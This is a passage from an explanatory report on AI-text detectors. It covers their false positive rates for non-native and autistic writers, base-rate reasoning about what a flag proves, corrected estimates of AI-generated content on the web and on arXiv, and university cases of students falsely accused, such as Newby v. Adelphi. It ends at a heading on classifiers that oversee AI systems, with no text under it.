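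The team ran 13 open detectors on both versions. For the 104,752 documents from before ChatGPT, any flag is almost certainly a false positive. The share flagged by some of the detectors was:

| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
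| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rates near 100% reflect the thresholds more than the writers. Park and colleagues converted every detector's raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 with a fixed formula and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting any threshold to human text. For log-likelihood, 0.5 on this scale corresponds to an average of −5.0. In Janga and Zhan's data, human passages of 200 tokens averaged −3.46 with a standard deviation of 0.42, so nearly all of them would score above −5.0. Unless the two teams' scoring models were very different, this threshold would flag nearly any human text of ordinary length, including text by native speakers.

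The 0.0% for Binoculars needs similar caution. The original method treats a low ratio as a sign of AI, but the paper's formula gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio. Unless the team inverted the ratio beforehand, they flagged the texts least likely to be AI under the original method. The paper's tables also give different values for some rates in the same period, such as 88.3% and 75.8% for RADAR. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on the threshold and recommend relying on the changes between versions.

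The same corrections made MAGE, RADAR and BiScope less likely to flag a document, but made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to. Scores generally shifted more where the editor had changed more. For example, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how much the scores moved.

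Professional editing raised the scores of most detectors based on word probabilities, perhaps because correcting a mistake replaces an unlikely word with a likely one. This complicates the explanation that Liang's team gave, because editing should reduce false flags if unpolished English causes them. Liang's team had asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, which has the opposite effect to correcting mistakes. A non-native writer may thus use plainer words than a native speaker, which lowers perplexity, and make more mistakes, which raises it.

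One of the three authors, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in whether editing protects its customers from false flags, though the mixed results do not simply promote its service. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot measure a gap between native and non-native writers. It also included no AI text, so it cannot show whether any of the 13 detectors was useful.

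### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and suspect their formal or repetitive style is the reason. Chambers and Kelley tested this with 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums about autism and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They took one post per user and excluded general-forum posts that mentioned autism or whose authors also appeared in the autism group.

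RoBERTa flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After allowing for features such as length and perplexity, the odds of a flag (the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag) were about 25% higher for the autism forums. At rates this low, the odds are nearly the same as the chance itself. Posts on the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher for the autism forums.

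The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Some people on the autism forums are not autistic, and some autistic people post in the general forums without saying so. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing probably hides part of the true difference. That is plausible if autism causes the difference, but the forums also cover different subjects, and a detector could respond to those.

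Perplexity and burstiness were about the same in the two groups or slightly higher on the autism forums, so the data did not support the suspicion that low values caused the extra flags there. Some posts also date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few of the flags may have been correct.

The study's main limitation is that it tested one detector from 2019, built to recognise a model that hardly anyone now uses. It is a reason to test current commercial detectors on autistic writers, but it does not show how they would perform. A better test would recruit people whose diagnosis is known, give everyone the same writing task and watch them write without AI.

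## How base rates determine what a flag proves

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it flags a work made by a human. Someone looking at a flagged essay needs a different probability, the chance that an AI wrote the essay given that it was flagged. This is the flag's predictive value, and it depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of AI-generated items among all the items the detector checks.

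### From counts to a formula

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A university runs 10,000 essays through it, and AI wrote 12% of them:

| | Essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| Human | 8,800 | 88 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,168 |

Of the 1,168 flags, 1,080 are right, or about 92%. Now suppose AI wrote only 1% of the essays. The 100 AI essays produce 90 correct flags and the 9,900 human essays produce 99 false ones, so only 48% of the flags are right. The detector is the same in both cases. As a formula:

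predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × FPR]

With a detection rate of 90%, it gives:

| Base rate | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 19% |
| 12% | 99% | 92% | 75% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

At a given base rate, the predictive value of a flag depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the FPR. Halving the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the FPR, and at a base rate of 12% and an FPR of 1%, either change lowers the predictive value from 92% to 86%. The calculation is often easier with odds, the chance that an item is AI-generated divided by the chance that it is not. A flag multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the FPR, which is 90 for the detector in the first example.

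When AI use is rare, a small error in the assumed FPR can greatly change the share of flags that are correct. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) tests exercises with target answers that AI assistants tend to give, so that students who copy blindly can be recognized by their answers. The test catches at least 95% of simulated copying. Based on teachers' estimates of how often genuine students would give the same answers, its FPR is under 0.1%, and at least 93% of flags are correct at a base rate of 1%. If we assume more cautiously that genuine students might give each target answer half the time, the FPR rises to about 2% and the minimum share of correct flags falls to 32%. The exercises also worked poorly for some assistants. Catching 95% of the work copied from GPT-5.4 would mean flagging about 26% of genuine students, and fewer than 4% of flags would be correct.

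### Why a 1% FPR does not mean 99% certainty

In the example with a 1% base rate, the 99 false flags are 1% of the 9,900 human essays but 52% of the 189 flagged ones. An accused student should care about the 52%, because it is the share of flags that are wrong. People often misread the 1% false positive rate, which describes the detector, as 99% certainty that a flagged person cheated.

Real World Data Science's *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework* (2023) showed why base rates matter for OpenAI's short-lived classifier, which caught 26% of AI texts and flagged 9% of human ones. A teacher needs to know how likely a flagged text is to be AI-written, and that also depends on how much of the homework AI wrote. If AI wrote 12% of it, only 28% of the classifier's flags would be right, and even if AI wrote half, about a quarter would be wrong.

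Psychologists call the mistake base-rate neglect. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes earlier studies that found it among medical students and staff. In one well-known question, a test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 people in 1,000 test positive and only one of them is ill. According to the paper, people make the mistake less often when they work with counts of people instead of percentages.

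A detector's score is easy to misread in a similar way. Suppose a company calibrates its scores on a collection of texts, half by humans and half by AI, so that 98% of the texts that score "98%" are AI-generated. In a class where AI wrote 12% of the essays, an essay with that score would have an 87% chance of being AI-generated. If AI wrote 1% of them, the chance would be 33%. Schnell points out that the chance can reach 100% only if no human could have written the text, which is an implausible assumption for ordinary prose.

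### Putting a limit on the share of false flags

Teachers rarely know the base rate in their own class, so Wheeler looks at the false positive rate on old writing instead of advertised accuracy. He puts Pangram's false positive rate on a set of legal briefs at 1 in 800. At that rate, with a detection rate of 90% and a base rate of 1%, 88% of flags would be right.

An institution with many submissions can also put an upper limit on the share of its flags that are wrong. False flags can't outnumber the FPR times the total number of items, so their share of all flags is at most the FPR divided by the share of items flagged. In the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero gave a high-confidence "AI" verdict to 9.0% of the 2023 essays and 29.4% of the 2025 ones. Its FPR on the older essays was at most 0.3%. If that rate still held, at most about 3% of the 2023 flags and 1%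 of the 2025 flags were wrong. Under the looser rule that also counts Pangram's "mixed" verdicts, the limit for 2025 is about 8%.

These figures are much more reassuring than the usual warnings about base rates. In Schnell's main example, the FPR is 5%, the base rate is 1%, and only 16% of flags are right, but neither rate is close to that of the 2025 essays. The warnings apply better to supervised exams and other settings where hardly anyone uses AI. Almost all of GPTZero's flags on the 2022 applicants were wrong, because those applicants had almost no chance to use ChatGPT.

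### Many essays per student

A student who writes 40 essays during a degree, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Do describes how Vanderbilt University applied Turnitin's stated false positive rate of about 1% to the roughly 75,000 papers it had checked in a year, which gives about 750 false flags if students wrote all the papers themselves. Northern Illinois University does the same calculation for the whole United States. If 2.235 million first-year students each write ten essays without AI, a 1% false positive rate produces 223,500 false flags.

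The 33% assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a false flag on one essay doesn't make a false flag on the same student's next essay more likely. If a detector instead reacts to a style of writing, it flags fewer people but flags them repeatedly. Take 1,000 honest students with 40 essays each, and 400 false flags in all:

| | Independent errors | Errors limited to one style |
|---|---|---|
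| Who is at risk | All students, 1% per essay | 50 students, 20% per essay |
| Students with at least one false flag | About 331 | 50 |
| Students with two or more | About 61 | 50 |
| Average number of flags for a flagged student | 1.2 | 8 |

The average false positive rate is 1% in both columns. If the errors are independent, a university that treats a second flag as confirmation would seldom be wrong, because few honest students would be flagged twice. But the same university would wrongly find all 50 honest students guilty if the errors were limited to one writing style.

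In the admissions data, errors clustered only slightly by applicant. GPTZero's loosest rule flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays. If errors had been independent across each applicant's five essays, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged, and 6.4% did. In 2022 the prediction was 7.7% and the actual figure 6.8%. Isley and colleagues also found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken English tests.

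*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that some clustering of false positives is unavoidable with any detector. Suppose a student's writing is so close to AI output that no test could flag the two at rates more than 5 percentage points apart. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must flag at least 75% of what this student writes. If 10% of students write like this, the average false positive rate across all students is at least 7.5%, even if the detector never wrongly flags anyone else.

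The proof is sound, but the 10% is an illustration, and the paper treats the real figure as something to be measured. The admissions essays suggest it is far lower. Pangram labelled as "AI" at most 0.1% of the essays from before ChatGPT had much effect. If Pangram catches at least 80% of AI essays, no more than about one applicant in 750 can have written that much like an AI. But applicants to a competitive master's programme may not be typical, and a group of beginners writing to a fixed template could well come closer to the paper's example.

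### When a second detector helps

A teacher might run a flagged essay through another detector. How much its agreement proves depends on how often the second detector flags human essays that the first has already flagged. Suppose both detectors catch 90% of AI essays, including 90% of those the other one catches, and both have an FPR of 1%. The base rate is 1%, so the first flag gives a 48% chance that AI wrote the essay:

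| Share of the first detector's false positives that the second also flags | Chance that AI wrote the essay after two flags |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 48% |

In the last row, the second flag is equally likely whether a person or an AI wrote the essay, and so it adds nothing.

The detectors of early 2023 often made the same mistakes. All seven that Liang's team tested wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would all have flagged at most three. Detectors that use similar methods are more likely to share errors. Three of the detectors that Park and colleagues ran with uncalibrated thresholds rely on word probabilities. Each flagged nearly every human document, so a flag from all three did not make an essay more suspicious.

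On old English web pages, by contrast, the open version of Pangram and Binoculars made false positives independently of each other. But for its agreement to count as evidence, the second detector must also catch AI text. Binoculars caught 73% of the AI texts in one benchmark. On the web pages, however, Visokay and colleagues fitted a statistical model and estimated that its detection rate minus its false positive rate was between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the kind of page. If that estimate is right, Binoculars flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so its agreement with Pangram's flags was almost no evidence that those pages were AI-generated.

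When two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, a pass from both is also weaker evidence that a human wrote the text. In that benchmark, Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of those the open version caught. Visokay and colleagues therefore left Pangram 4 out of their main model to avoid counting nearly the same evidence twice.

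### Evidence about one person

The base rate is a starting probability for someone about whom nothing else is known. Drafts, earlier work or a conversation about the essay can change that probability. In an invented example, 80% of honest students can produce a full history of drafts, but only 5% of students who had an AI write their essay can. Such a history is 16 times as likely from an honest student, so it divides the odds that the student used AI by 16. If the base rate is 12%, the history lowers the probability to under 1%. A flag from the detector in the first example then raises it to only 43%, compared with 92% for a student about whom the teacher knows nothing else.

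Schnell compares a detector, which has only the finished text, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the last answer. An instructor can ask why the student picked an example, where a fact came from, or whether the argument holds under a new assumption, and each answer is new evidence. But the answers can mislead, because time pressure, weak spoken English or an unfamiliar format can make an honest student do badly. If a second-language writer is more likely both to be falsely flagged and to struggle in an interview, the two pieces of evidence share a cause, and multiplying them as if they were independent overstates the evidence against the student. A teacher's impression that the essay "sounds like AI" has the same weakness, since the teacher may be reacting to the same features as the detector.

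Base rates drawn from group statistics can also be unfair to individuals. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of the international applicants and 39% of the domestic ones. An admissions officer who used these figures as starting probabilities would treat the same flag as stronger evidence against an international applicant. This might be accurate on average, but it would count other people's conduct against an applicant who wrote every word. An applicant's own drafts avoid this problem because they are evidence about that applicant alone.

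### Estimating how much of a collection is AI-made

Detectors can be more useful for a whole collection than for any item in it. The flagged share of a collection consists of correct and false flags:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × FPR

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (detection rate − FPR)

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 4% false positive rate flags 1,432 of 10,000 essays. The true share of AI-generated essays is (0.1432 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04), or 12%. About a quarter of the flags are wrong, but the estimated share is exact as long as the detection and false positive rates are exact. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

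*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) examines a decision by arXiv, a server for research papers, to stop accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, which arXiv blamed on a flood of AI-generated reviews. One of the paper's methods estimates the AI share of a group of papers from the adjectives in them. For papers from 2020 to 2022, when the share should have been close to zero, it estimated 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. After correction for these false positives, the estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% and 14.0%. If the method missed no AI papers, the uncorrected estimates would have been about 32% and 16%, and false positives would account for more than half of the gap between them. Reviews are also much rarer than other papers, so Elazar and Antoniak estimate that in 2025 the ban targeted only about a sixth as many AI-generated papers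 as it left alone.

Visokay and colleagues' study of web content applies the same idea on a larger scale, to 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web between January 2019 and August 2026. The open Pangram detector, set for a false positive rate of 1%, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before ChatGPT. Without correction, these flags would have made AI text seem common on the web before ChatGPT existed. The false positives clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

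The team estimated a separate false positive rate for each kind of page, grouped by language, length, type of domain and how well connected the site was. They took detection rates from benchmarks, because nobody knows which web pages are AI-generated. The corrected share of AI-generated pages for August 2026 was about 24% overall, 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

The bilingual pages show that a detector too inaccurate to judge individuals can still be used to estimate the AI share of a group. The study puts the pages' true AI share at 20.2%. If the detector catches 72% of AI pages, as it did in one benchmark, and its FPR is still 28.5%, it will flag about 3,730 of every 10,000 bilingual pages, and about 2,270 of those flags will be wrong. A researcher can subtract the 2,270 without knowing which pages they are. If the pages were students' essays, the school would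 have to accuse particular students, and about three in five accusations would be false.

The correction still depends on accurate error rates, and mistakes in them matter more when the detector is weak. If the FPR on bilingual pages had fallen 3.5 points to 25% since 2021, the same 3,730 flags would imply a true share of 26% instead of 20%. An equal drop for English-only pages would raise the estimate only from 33% to 36%, because the detection rate and the FPR are further apart for those pages. The non-English estimates are also less certain because the detector caught only 36% of the AI texts in the one non-English benchmark, which contains output from 2023 models.

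Visokay and colleagues say nobody should treat their detectors' outputs as conclusive evidence of authorship. They cite the Caine Prize for African Writing, which in October 2026 put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the study appeared. Knowing how much of the web is AI-generated does not help the organisers decide whether one story is.

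## Students accused on the basis of AI detectors

Schools regularly have to decide whether an author is honest after a detector flags one piece of work, the same problem the Caine Prize organisers faced. Many of the disputes involve Turnitin, which in April 2023 added an AI detector to plagiarism software that universities already used.

### What the teacher sees

When a student uploads an essay, Turnitin's software drops headings, lists, references and anything else that is not ordinary prose. If at least 300 words remain, a model scores each sentence between 0 and 1 and labels it AI if the score is above a threshold. The teacher sees the percentage of sentences with that label, so an essay with 14 of its 40 sentences labelled AI gets 35%. Turnitin shows only an asterisk for percentages below 20%. Students see the result only if the teacher shares it.

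The 35% is a share of sentences, not the probability that the student cheated. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guidance for universities, mistakenly describes detector scores as likelihoods, giving 85% as an example. Turnitin says the result for a document of a few hundred words is mostly "all or nothing" because its model scores the text as a single segment, so a score of 100% on a short essay may come from one mistake.

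Turnitin says its false positive rate for documents is under 1%, counting only human-written documents that score above 20% as false positives. The company checks each new version on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. At a rate just under 1%, the detector would wrongly flag almost 7,000 of them.

The company's other figure, about 4% for sentences, is of little use to an accused student. Turnitin calls it a false positive rate, but Chechitelli explains it as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. If a student wrote the whole essay, every highlighted sentence is a mistake. Chechitelli adds that 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences are directly next to real AI writing, so the figure largely reflects documents that mix human and AI writing.

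Turnitin tells teachers not to use the percentage as the sole basis for action. Chechitelli suggests asking the student to explain the essay and how they wrote it. Turnitin lists kinds of human writing that the detector may get wrong, such as text that repeats itself, varies little in structure, or paraphrases without adding ideas.

Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reports that Ken Sahib, a multilingual student at Berkeley College in New York, received a zero on a summary of a reading. His teacher wrote that every AI detection tool had given the same result and added, "You know what you are doing." The teacher took the agreement as confirmation, but different detectors can misjudge the same kind of prose. Sahib eventually passed the course.

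### Drafts and search histories

An accused student has to give evidence about work usually done alone at home. In one of the first well-known cases, in 2023, William Quarterman, a final-year student at the University of California, Davis, received a zero on a take-home history exam and was accused of using ChatGPT, according to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*. GPTZero had supported his professor's suspicion, and she referred him to the student discipline office. UCLA Faculty Association's *AI at Davis* (2023), quoting USA Today, reports that he said the process caused "full-blown panic attacks." Mollenkamp (2023), in *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple*, reports that the university cleared him after he produced the edit history of his Google Doc.

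Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, received a zero from her professor for a mock cover letter worth 15% of her final grade. *A new headache for honest students* (Holtermann, 2025) reports that Turnitin had flagged the letter, although its edit history showed two days of drafting and revision. NextDraft's *I Know You Are But What Am AI?* reports that her grade was restored.

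Edit logs are strong evidence because they record how a text was written, but they don't prove authorship conclusively. In The Morningside Post's *No Artificial Ingredients* (2025), an accused student realises that a cheat could paste in AI text line by line. The student had never logged into ChatGPT, and so had no record of use to show. A log with long deletions and abandoned paragraphs would be harder to fake than one in which finished sentences appear in order. Some students have no log because they wrote by hand or in a program that doesn't save versions.

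In 2025, Turnitin flagged three of Kelsey Auman's assignments in the final course of her master's degree in public health at the University at Buffalo. The first dated from February, but Auman said that nobody told her until April. She also said that Turnitin's score was the only evidence the university presented during the review. According to Government Technology's *University at Buffalo Students Protest Use of AI Detection Tool*, there were also discrepancies in her sources and citations. The university cleared her after she sent her professor the browser history of the websites she had consulted. A classmate whose graduation was in doubt no longer faced a delay.

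Browser history shows that Auman did the reading, but it cannot show that she wrote every sentence. She raised this difficulty in WKBW's *‘Why would I cheat’* when she asked, "How do you prove a negative?" The university says that privacy law prevents it from discussing individual students, and that its standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), requires more than a detector's score. That is compatible with Auman's account if the score was enough to open a review and threaten a graduation date, but not enough for a finding.

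More than 1,100 people signed Auman's petition against the detector. One signer wrote that at least seven of the 24 people in a class had been falsely accused. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays, its errors were independent and each student submitted one essay, it would flag seven or more of 24 honest students in fewer than one class in 100 million. The assignment may have produced prose that the detector tended to misjudge, or some of the seven may have used AI. The count may also be wrong, since nobody checked it.

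### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

The fullest public record of a disputed accusation comes from a New York court. Orion Newby, who is autistic, was in his first semester at Adelphi University and in its support programme for students with disabilities. In November 2024 he submitted a history essay he had worked on with one of the programme's tutors, and his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero.

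Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Oelze also wrote that it lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student", and that Newby had admitted using the writing assistant Grammarly. Newby denied this and said he had mentioned a tutor's help with grammar, according to Newsday. His parents ran the essay through ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own detector, and both rated it human-written.

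Michael LaCombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that he was responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. The next day Oelze told Newby by email that he had expected LaCombe's office to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He advised Newby to write back and repeat that the essay was not AI-written. Newby appealed, and LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later.

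Newby sued in July 2025. On January 28, 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. The New York Supreme Court, where she sits, is a trial court despite its name. When it reviews discipline at a private university, it can ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. Marber had several grounds:

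- Oelze's email undermined the charge.
- Adelphi had not allowed Newby an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct promises.
- LaCombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- LaCombe had also decided the appeal against his own ruling.

The first ground is debatable, because Oelze's email criticised the procedure but did not say that he had changed his mind about the essay. The last ground is the most useful to other students, because it does not depend on what any professor wrote. The other detectors' results were weak evidence that the student wrote the essay, since detectors also miss AI text, but Marber required only that Adelphi consider them.

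The judge, Marber, ruled that Adelphi had failed to justify its accusation against Orion Newby. She did not decide whether he had used AI to write the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* begins by reporting that the court found he had not. She also did not rule on whether Turnitin was accurate, though Adelphi had defended it in court as reliable and accurate. Adelphi later said that it was evaluating the decision, and it does not appear to have appealed.

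Newby's mother said the family spent six figures on legal costs to overturn an order to attend a workshop. Few students could afford that, and many would sensibly attend the workshop even if innocent.

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over a written exam, lost a comparable case. Steptoe explains that a professor had found the answers inconsistent with Yang's earlier writing and noticed ideas the class had not covered. In October 2025 a federal court dismissed Yang's complaint because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal.

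Steptoe contrasts this with *Newby*, where the professor used a detector. But *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use*, published in The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter that defends the Minnesota professors, reports that their university also presented GPTZero results at the hearing. Both universities used a detector, and the courts treated them differently mainly because their procedures differed.

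In England and Wales, students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) without going to court. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an international student who said the flagged text came from looking up synonyms on Google. The OIA criticised the university for not asking whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. It upheld the complaint only in part, because the university had also reasonably concluded that the student colluded. In another case, Turnitin flagged an essay that cited nonexistent references. The student said these were mistakes in recording sources, and the university agreed to reconsider the case after the OIA questioned its reasoning. A nonexistent reference is better evidence than a detector's percentage because anyone can check whether a reference exists,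 although careless note-taking can also produce one.

### Thousands of referrals in Australia

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). One case involved Madeleine, a nursing student who received an email about an "Academic Integrity Concern" during her final placement. ACU took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

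Turnitin's detector gave a paramedic student's essay an AI score of 84%. When the student asked for more evidence, they received the same essay without the highlighting. The student replied with dozens of pages of evidence. ACU staff had also asked accused students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

Deputy vice-chancellor Tania Broadley called the internal figures "substantially overstated". She said that the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. These figures are hard to reconcile with the internal documents. If the university confirmed the other three-quarters of referrals, breaches without AI would make up about 38% of all referrals, but according to the documents, only 10% of referrals were unrelated to AI. Either the documents exaggerate the share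 related to AI, as Broadley's answer implies, or many accusations of AI use ended without a finding of AI use.

Broadley also said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But students described waiting months, and emails that Bergin saw indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. It will not say how many students it wrongly accused. The dismissals would not by themselves show this, since a university can dismiss a case for lack of evidence.

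### Why nobody knows how many accusations are false

Washington State University has published one of the few figures on outcomes. Its February 2026 memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), reports that 33% of its hearing board's cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector's result without other evidence, which the university already prohibited. Some of these students may have used AI, so the 33% is a rate of unproven accusations.

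Some false accusations never reach a hearing. A teacher can lower a grade without filing a report, and an innocent student may accept a mild penalty to avoid months of uncertainty. Some guilty students also deny using AI, so a denial alone doesn't show that an accusation was false.

Multiplying the number of papers by a detector's error rate can estimate false flags but not how many students are accused, because nobody knows how many teachers act on a flag. Davis applies a 1% error rate to the 148,547 assessments that Washington State ran through Turnitin in autumn 2024 and gets about 1,485 false flags. But some of the assessments were probably AI-written, and if a fifth were, the figure would be about 1,190. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applies the same method to papers from 2022, which is safer because ChatGPT came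 out only at the end of November that year.

In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 20% of Black teenagers said that a teacher had wrongly flagged their schoolwork as AI-generated, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of white teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, so it does not show whether the flags were wrong. Software alone may not explain the gap, because most of the open detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested flagged Black pupils' essays less often than other pupils'. Teachers may check some pupils' work more than others', or trust those pupils' denials less.

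Some honest students also change how they work because they fear being flagged. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025), a reprint of Holtermann's article, describes students who record their screens for hours while doing homework. In ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, the lawyer Jason Turchin recommends keeping search histories and every draft. In the same article, another lawyer, Jason Ostendorf, says detectors are more likely to flag more polished writing. A student who believes this has a reason to leave mistakes in. Leaving them in may not help, though, because professional editing raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others.

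### Universities that switched detection off, and those that kept it

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, four months after its launch. Turnitin had switched it on with less than 24 hours' notice and at first gave customers no way to turn it off. Vanderbilt's other reasons included false positives, possible bias against non-native writers and the lack of a detailed explanation of how the detector worked. Turnitin has since published more about its method but concedes it may not always be able to explain an individual prediction in simple terms.

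The University of Waterloo stopped using Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on the detectors' unreliability and their bias against students whose first language is not English. In its *AI Detection Tools and Position Statement*, Boise State University declines to endorse any detector, partly because detection may create a culture of distrust.

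Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Davis mentions the false flags and the students' "growing distress and anger", and objects that students cannot see the score. A student who could see it might approach the instructor before being accused. Showing the score would help honest students, but it would also let dishonest ones revise until the score fell.

Institutions that keep the detector usually describe it as a prompt for further checks. At the University of Melbourne, deputy vice-chancellor Gregor Kennedy told the student magazine Farrago that a report alone is not enough to justify an allegation. The magazine's interviews with students, tutors and student advocates suggest that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence. SUNY New Paltz's *Faculty* guidance warns instructors not to treat a positive result as proof. Fresno State's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection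 Pilot* gave instructors the detector for 2025–26 to support "academic integrity conversations" and promised to notify students.

Some courses at schools in Broward County, Florida, belong to international programmes that require teachers to confirm that work is the student's own before it goes to outside examiners. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reports that the programmes do not require detection software, but that the district chose Turnitin as one way of meeting the requirement. Teachers there make the final decision.

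### Arguments for keeping detectors

Some Washington State instructors defended the detector after the cancellation, saying they had used it to decide which submissions to compare with a student's earlier writing. They pointed out in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* that the university already prohibited accusations based on the score alone, so much of the memo concerned a misuse that was against the rules. A university could enforce that rule and keep the tool. Davis replied that students' complaints about false accusations were still concerning, even though faculty generally don't rely on the software alone. The hearing board's 33% figure also suggests that a written prohibition had not been enough.

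Without a detector, teachers still suspect students, and they make mistakes too, as the lecturers who judged the German thesis excerpts did. Davis cites a paper in which even people experienced with AI wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts, which is higher than Turnitin's stated false positive rate. He concludes that a person's suspicion is not sufficient proof either.

This is a good argument against replacing a score with a hunch, but combining the two also has a weakness. A teacher who has just seen "100%" may read the essay differently, so an impression that it lacks the student's voice is no longer independent evidence. Teachers could reduce this problem by writing down their concerns before opening the report. A detector also checks every submission, while a teacher may have doubts about only a few, so the detector can wrongly flag more students even if its error rate is lower.

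Supporters also argue that detection deters cheating and protects students who do their own work. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that doing nothing would be "very counterproductive" if students learned they could get top grades with AI. He also said it is usually difficult to establish with enough certainty that a person used AI.

It is unclear how much detectors deter students from using AI. In *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, Jha (2026) reports Turnitin's estimate that 53.6% of the Australian tertiary submissions it checked between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI. Use was therefore common even where students knew that software might check their work, though some of it was probably permitted and it might have been higher without detection. If Turnitin wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the submissions, fewer than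 one flag in 50 was wrong. However, Turnitin's stated false-positive rate may not apply to everything in the estimate, because that rate excludes low scores.

Markus Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, thinks universities are looking for the wrong kind of evidence. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026), he argues that a hearing can examine the source and date of a copied paragraph, but a detector's score comes without an explanation. He wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. Supervised writing and oral exams would make many accusations unnecessary, but they take staff time and are hardest to arrange in online courses. Washington State's instructors were especially worried about those courses, and the university cancelled the detector mid-semester while it was still discussing what other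 help to offer them.

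## What false positives imply for classifiers that oversee AI systems

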